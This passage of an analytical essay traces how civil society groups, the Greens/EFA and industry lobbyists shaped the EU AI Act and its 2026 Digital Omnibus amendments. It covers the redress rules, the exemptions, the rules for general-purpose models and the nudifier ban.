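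However, the NGO draft and Parliament's text may share a common source, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. Both closely follow its articles on complaints, judicial remedies and compensation. Parliament's text also refers to a "data subject", the GDPR's term for a person whose data somebody processes, and gives complainants a remedy under "Article 78". In the GDPR, Article 78 gives people the right to take a data protection authority to court, but in the AI Act proposal it amended a directive on marine equipment. At least part of Parliament's redress chapter therefore seems to come from the GDPR, directly or through another member's amendment, so its similarity to the NGO draft is not enough to credit the organisations with it.

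Several groups can also use the same paper. Benifei's amendment 1154, which would have created a right not to be subject to AI systems that break the rules, repeats Article 55a of the NGO draft word for word. This is good evidence that the organisations reached the rapporteur's office as well as the Greens. The organisations therefore look more influential and the Greens less necessary, since the same ideas had another route into the text. Parliament still left this right out of its chapter on remedies.

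It is also uncertain who influenced whom. The working draft has no date, and organisations often discuss their wording with sympathetic members before they publish it, so a Green adviser could have suggested a sentence that later reached the group in an NGO paper. A member who copied an article may also have already wanted the policy and used the existing text to save work.

Suresh, Radojević, Salvi and colleagues (2023) tried this kind of matching on a larger scale in *Studying Lobby Influence in the European Parliament*, using language-processing software to compare lobby groups' position papers with members' speeches. The software looked for similar meaning as well as shared words, so it could find links that a search for copied phrases would miss. Nobody has a list of true cases of influence to test such a method against, so they compared its results with retweets between members and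 lobby groups and with members' disclosed meetings. These are reasonable signs of contact or sympathy, but they do not show that a member would have acted differently without the lobby group.

Text comparison also misses influence that doesn't show up in the wording of amendments. If an organisation persuaded a hesitant Renew member to vote for an S&D amendment, that may have mattered more than any copied paragraph.

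### Three exemptions

The organisations also tried to stop exemptions that would exclude systems from the rules altogether. They mostly failed because governments wanted the exemptions and, in one case, so did companies.

**National security.** The Commission had excluded only military systems. The Council added national security, and ECNL's paper argued against a blanket exemption. Governments had a serious legal argument, that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and a practical one, that intelligence services cannot publish details of how they work. But the Act does not define national security, so a government might use the label for surveillance of protesters or journalists, and a court could review this only if somebody found out. The EU's Court of Justice had ruled in 2020, in cases about communications data, that governments cannot avoid EU law merely by invoking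 national security.

Parliament did not include the exemption in its position, but the final Act has it. The exemption covers systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, by public bodies or private companies. The use must be exclusive, so if the police take over an intelligence service's system for ordinary criminal investigations, the Act applies to that use.

**Migration and border databases.** The EU runs several large databases on foreigners, covering visas, asylum seekers' fingerprints and border crossings, among other things. The Commission proposed to exempt AI components put into use in these databases before the Act had applied for a year, unless a change in the databases' own laws significantly altered the components. EDRi, Access Now, PICUM and Statewatch wanted the Act to cover all the components. The Greens asked for less in amendment 2948, which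 on its most natural reading would have removed the extra year and brought older systems under the Act only once someone significantly changed them.

The case for an exemption was practical. The databases have their own legislation, they are connected to each other, and some were already years behind schedule. Parliament responded by giving operators four years to comply. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, components in use before August 2027 have until the end of 2030. The open-ended exemption therefore became a long delay, perhaps because of the organisations' work. During the delay, most of the Act's protections will not cover people whose visa or asylum cases depend on these components, although the bans already apply. Migration authorities and the police also register their other high-risk systems in a non-public part of the EU database.

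**Systems that providers judge not to be high-risk.** The Commission's proposal treated every system on its list of high-risk uses as high-risk. Benifei's amendment 1413 would have made this explicit. Companies and several governments objected that the list would also cover trivial tools, such as a program that finds duplicate job applications, and that compliance costs would be disproportionate to the danger. The objection was reasonable for some products, and the dispute was over who should decide which products those were.

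In Parliament's version, a provider that thought its system posed no significant risk had to notify the national authority, which had three months to object. The final Act removed this check. Under Article 6, a provider can decide for itself that a listed system is not high-risk if, for example, it performs a narrow procedural task or only does preparatory work for a human assessment. The provider must write down its reasons and register the system. Listed systems that profile people always count as high-risk.

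The organisations objected that a provider has a financial interest in finding its own product harmless. Supporters of the rule could answer that the authorities can ask for the provider's reasons, reclassify the system and fine a provider that has cheated, but this depends on the authorities having enough staff to check. The Greens had proposed the opposite approach in amendment 2160, which would have required an independent body to assess the systems on the list before sale.

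This exemption also weakens the duties the organisations did win. The impact assessment, the duty to inform people and the right to an explanation apply only to high-risk systems. If a provider wrongly classifies a system for assessing benefit claims as not high-risk, the welfare office has no duty under these rules to examine its effects. A claimant who loses money may never learn that the office used a system they could complain about.

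## Civil society and industry lobbying compared

Companies had lobbied to be allowed to decide for themselves that a system is not high-risk. Uber, for example, told the Commission that it was "problematic" to classify all AI systems used in employment as high-risk. More than a hundred civil society organisations called the proposed exemption a "dangerous loophole", and Parliament's own legal service criticised it for leaving so much to producers. The negotiators still agreed to it in principle in late October 2023, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte*. Companies had more access and more money than their critics, but it is harder to show how much this mattered, since several governments wanted the exemption too.

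### Who met the lawmakers

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, has twice counted the meetings on AI that members of Parliament declared. *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (Schyns, 2023) reports 1,012 meetings with 551 lobbyists. Companies accounted for 391 of the meetings and trade associations for 174, a total of 565 with business. The second count covered 2023 up to October and also included meetings held by senior Commission officials.

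| | Members of Parliament, 2019 to January 2023 | Members of Parliament, 2023 | Senior Commission officials, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meetings on AI | 1,012 | 277 | 97 |
| With business | 565 (56%) | 185 (67%) | 84 (87%) |
| With civil society | About 130 (13%) | About one in ten | 12 (12%) |

In Parliament, the best-known civil society organisations had better access than these totals suggest. Google had the most meetings in the first count, with 28, but the consumer organisation BEUC came second with 18. EDRi had 11, one more than Meta, and AlgorithmWatch had nine, as many as Bosch and Huawei. The imbalance came largely from the number of companies and associations seeking meetings. It was greater at the Commission, where Google alone had ten meetings in 2023, only two fewer than all civil society organisations together.

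The two sides also tended to meet different politicians. Greens/EFA and The Left reported nearly half of the civil society meetings in the first count, but only 13 per cent of those with industry. The EPP and Renew reported 61 per cent of the industry meetings and 23 per cent of those with civil society. *MEPs and their lobby meetings, one year in* (Porche, 2025), an analysis for Transparency International EU, shows a similar divide across all subjects in the Parliament elected in 2024. This was a weakness for the organisations, because they spent much of their time with members who already agreed with them, while the votes they lacked were in Renew and the EPP.

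Uneven reporting may explain some of the divide. Until November 2023, only committee chairs, rapporteurs and shadow rapporteurs had to declare their meetings. This included Van Sparrentak and Lagodinsky, while most of their colleagues could choose. Some members who had to report did so only after the Observatory contacted them, and the far-right Identity and Democracy group had reported no meetings on AI. Assistants did not have to declare meetings, although one told Schyns that successful lobbyists prefer to meet assistants because assistants do the drafting. The rules now cover all members and their assistants. A year after the 2024 election, every Greens/EFA member had published meetings, but 88 members of Parliament had published none.

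The counts also give a short courtesy call the same weight as a two-hour session on legal wording, and they include any meeting with AI in its title, even if it did not concern the Act. The first count used slightly broader search terms than the second, so the rise from 56 to 67 per cent is less certain than the imbalance. Neither count covers the Council, where diplomats do not have to declare meetings and where the organisations lost most of their demands.

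The Observatory has an interest in finding that companies have too much influence. Readers can trust its counts more than its conclusions about what the meetings achieved, because the counts come from public declarations that anyone can check.

### Money

The technology industry's spending on EU lobbying rose from €97 million in 2021 to €113 million in 2023, according to the Observatory's figures, and reached €151 million in 2025. These sums cover lobbying on all EU laws, so the amount spent on the AI Act is unknown. Even so, €113 million is about 60 times EDRi's entire income in 2022, which also funded work on other subjects.

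The organisations' own funding is also open to criticism. EDRi depends on grants from large foundations, which voters do not control, and it takes a little money from technology companies. Schyns objected that nine of the academics and civil society representatives on the Commission's AI expert group had funding ties to large technology firms. By that standard, EDRi does too. In its defence, EDRi publishes its donors, its demands would have burdened most AI developers, and foundations have no AI products to sell. But independence from industry does not give an organisation a public mandate, and relatively few people had signed the petition against facial recognition.

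### Two ways of lobbying

Civil society and industry drafted their proposals in much the same way. Civil society organisations wrote amendments that a member could paste into Parliament's forms. Meta went further and sent member states a 134-page document in the four-column layout that the trilogue negotiators used. It replaced the column for the draft agreement with "Meta's suggestion" and gave reasons for rewording dozens of articles and sub-articles.

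Civil society and industry lobbying differed in timing and secrecy. The digital rights organisations published their main papers while members were still preparing amendments. Meta sent its redraft privately to governments during the trilogues, and the public can read it only because Corporate Europe Observatory obtained it from the Swedish government under freedom of information rules. Microsoft seems to have been well informed. On 13 October 2023, four days before the press reported a new plan to regulate models in tiers, it sent governments an "updated position" that fitted the plan.

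Both sides collected signatures to show that their support went beyond the usual lobbyists, and the digital rights organisations did so through open letters. In September 2022, BSA, a software trade association that Microsoft helped create, organised a letter against regulating general-purpose AI. Large technology companies asked small businesses to sign it, but the European Digital SME Alliance advised its members not to because it saw no benefit for them. Allied for Startups did sign. Its sponsors include Google, Apple, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, though it says it forms its positions with its member associations and that sponsors have no vote.

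The companies also had leverage that campaign groups lacked, because they could withhold something governments wanted. In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, toured European capitals and said the company would "cease operating" in the EU if it could not comply, a threat he later withdrew. The organisations' advantages were that they had national members and that their arguments did not serve a commercial interest.

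### The dispute over general-purpose models

The Commission's proposal regulated uses of AI, which left a gap for models with no fixed use. When MEPs tabled amendments in 2022, Greens/EFA and The Left proposed treating any system with "undetermined or indeterminate" uses as high-risk. Renew wanted the original developer to meet only the rules on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The ECR wanted no obligations unless someone used the system for a high-risk purpose.

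The companies mainly argued that a developer cannot meet the high-risk requirements without knowing what a system will be used for. Testing a model for bias in hiring, for example, is very different from testing it for errors in medical advice. Google and Microsoft therefore wanted the duties to fall on whoever adapted a model for a high-risk task. But the company adapting a model usually cannot inspect its training data or change how it was built, so a small firm might have to answer for faults that only Google or OpenAI could find and fix.

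ChatGPT's release in November 2022 made the question urgent. In March 2023, Benifei and Tudorache suggested classifying systems that write complex texts without human oversight as high-risk. MEPs declared 67 meetings on AI that month, more than in any other month of 2023. Van Sparrentak told Corporate Europe Observatory that OpenAI had demonstrated ChatGPT and asked for "flexibility", and that Microsoft's ethics team had pushed for voluntary commitments.

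By June Parliament had dropped the high-risk classification and written a separate article for what it called foundation models. Their developers would have to show how they dealt with foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. Developers of generative models would also have to disclose that content came from AI and publish a summary of the copyrighted material they had trained on. The Observatory attributes the retreat from the high-risk classification to the lobbying. That is plausible, but Axel Voss of the EPP had also reasonably objected that the earlier plan would treat many harmless activities as high-risk.

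The organisations thought Parliament had given up too much. Sarah Chander of EDRi said Parliament's position was "much less broad" than its earlier work on general-purpose systems. The Greens had also asked for more at first, but their negotiators now had to defend the compromise.

During the trilogues, Google, Microsoft and Meta opposed the copyright disclosures and the reporting of environmental impact. Microsoft also wanted to remove references to independent experts. In an open letter, 150 European companies then warned of "disproportionate compliance costs" and a productivity gap with the United States. One of the letter's initiators was Cédric O, a former French digital minister then advising Mistral AI, a French start-up founded that spring. He argued that Parliament's rules would in effect prevent Europe from developing its own large language models.

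This argument swayed governments that lobbying by American firms alone might not have. France hoped that Mistral would become a European rival to OpenAI, and Germany had Aleph Alpha, which had recently raised $500 million. A sceptic could reply that Mistral had only 18 employees and that foundation models depended on computing power controlled by a few American companies, but rules that were too expensive for a small developer might strengthen the same American companies they were meant to control.

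In October the negotiators were considering a top tier for the most capable models, with regular checks by outside auditors. Google wanted them to reject the tier, while Microsoft wanted them to regulate only the most capable models. In November France, Germany and Italy reportedly opposed any binding rules for foundation models, and Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting.

The final Act sets two tiers of binding rules for general-purpose AI models. Under Article 53, providers must document their models, give information to companies that build on them, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training content. Open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless they pose a "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk if training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a measure of computation. Under Article 55, providers of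 models that pose a systemic risk must also test them, reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and attack.

The companies therefore lost on copyright, and the three governments did not keep binding duties out of the law. But the Act does not require regular outside audits, and it lets providers use a code of practice to show compliance. The Greens and The Left did not get the high-risk classification they wanted. The result is still much stronger than the Observatory expected in November 2023, when it warned of "a severe weakening or scrapping" of the requirements.

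### The law reopens

In July 2025, before most of the Act applied, 43 associations asked the Commission not to delay or reopen it, according to Agence Europe's *EDRi, BEUC and over 40 associations urge European Commission not to simplify*. The Commission still proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI that November, mainly to postpone the high-risk rules. The delay had a practical justification, since the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were not ready. The organisations replied that the Commission should finish the standards and help companies apply the law. They also objected that it had proposed major changes without an impact assessment.

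Under one change, which had little to do with the standards, providers that declared their own systems not to be high-risk would no longer have to register them in the public EU database. The organisations wanted to keep registration mandatory because outsiders might otherwise never learn that a company had exempted itself.

Greens/EFA took up the demand. Its new negotiators, Van Sparrentak and the Czech Pirate Markéta Gregorová, tabled amendment 199, which deleted the Commission's change. The European Parliament's *Amendementen 171* (2026) contains seven other amendments with the same effect, from S&D, Renew, The Left and some EPP members. The EPP members argued that providers had to assess their systems anyway, so registration added little work. The Left also proposed abolishing the self-exemption altogether, which would have met the organisations' original objection.

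Parliament adopted its position on 26 March by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. Both Parliament and the Council kept the registration duty. By then Greens/EFA was trying to improve the Omnibus, while its allies, the digital rights organisations, wanted to stop it. On 15 April, EDRi's *Open Letter* (2026), "EU lawmakers must safeguard the AI Act", called on the EU institutions to reject the Omnibus. The 41 organisations and experts who signed it included Access Now, AlgorithmWatch and Amnesty.

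The full text of Amnesty International's *Open Letter* shows that its signatories still shared some specific demands with the Greens/EFA group. The signatories opposed Parliament's plan to move AI in products such as medical devices out of the Act's main high-risk rules. Van Sparrentak had criticised the same plan in March, blaming German Christian Democrats for it. In the final deal, the negotiators moved only machinery out of those rules. They also kept the registration duty, although providers will have to publish less information.

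### Was the "nudifier" ban a shared demand?

The letter did not mention the change that Greens/EFA promoted most, a ban on "nudifier" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into nude or sexual images. Greens/EFA said in *AI ‘nudifier ban’ will protect women and children in EU* (2026) that it had initiated the ban.

Gregorová and Van Sparrentak proposed a ban on non-consensual intimate deepfakes in amendment 175, but members of S&D, Renew, The Left and the ECR proposed similar bans at the same stage. Public anger had grown after users of the chatbot Grok made sexualised images of real people, including children, and child protection groups were campaigning for a worldwide ban. The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* reports that France and Spain championed the ban in the Council, and that Germany and Slovakia joined them in threatening to block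 the Omnibus without it. The Greens may have raised the idea first in Parliament's negotiations, but it had powerful supporters who did not depend on them.

The digital rights organisations differed in emphasis. In *Addition to the AI Act*, a policy brief for AlgorithmWatch, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) strongly supported the ban but wanted to limit it to systems without reasonable safeguards, partly to protect open-source developers. The Greens' amendment had no such limit. The final law allows image generators with adequate safeguards, as AlgorithmWatch wanted, though the brief acknowledged that Parliament and the Council had already adopted some of the wording it favoured.

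EDRi agreed that the harm was serious, but objected to putting the ban in this law. EDRi's *AI Omnibus deal* (2026) pointed out that the Act already had a procedure for reviewing its list of bans, and that emotion recognition against migrants remained legal. It warned that a "headline ban" should not distract from the weaker safeguards elsewhere. The group and AlgorithmWatch therefore shared the goal of a ban, but there was no joint campaign for it like the one against facial recognition.

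### The final vote

The deal of 7 May postponed the rules for most high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to August 2028. Nine organisations, including EDRi, Access Now, AlgorithmWatch and Amnesty, produced a joint analysis of the deal, according to AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus*. EDRi asked Parliament to reject the deal.

Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* records that 35 Greens/EFA members voted in favour, two voted against and nine abstained. The Left was much closer to the organisations' position, as 31 of its 41 members who voted opposed the law. Most abstentions came from groups on the right, some of which thought the law did not go far enough in cutting rules.

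Pisonero Hernández reported in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* that, during the debate, Greens/EFA joined The Left in saying that the EU had "yielded to blackmail" by reopening the Act. After the vote, Van Sparrentak called the result a "Green win" and said the group had kept deregulation "to a minimum". The law would have passed even if every Green had voted against it, so the group could have followed the organisations' advice without endangering the ban on nudifiers. But Van Sparrentak and Gregorová would have been opposing a deal they had helped to negotiate.
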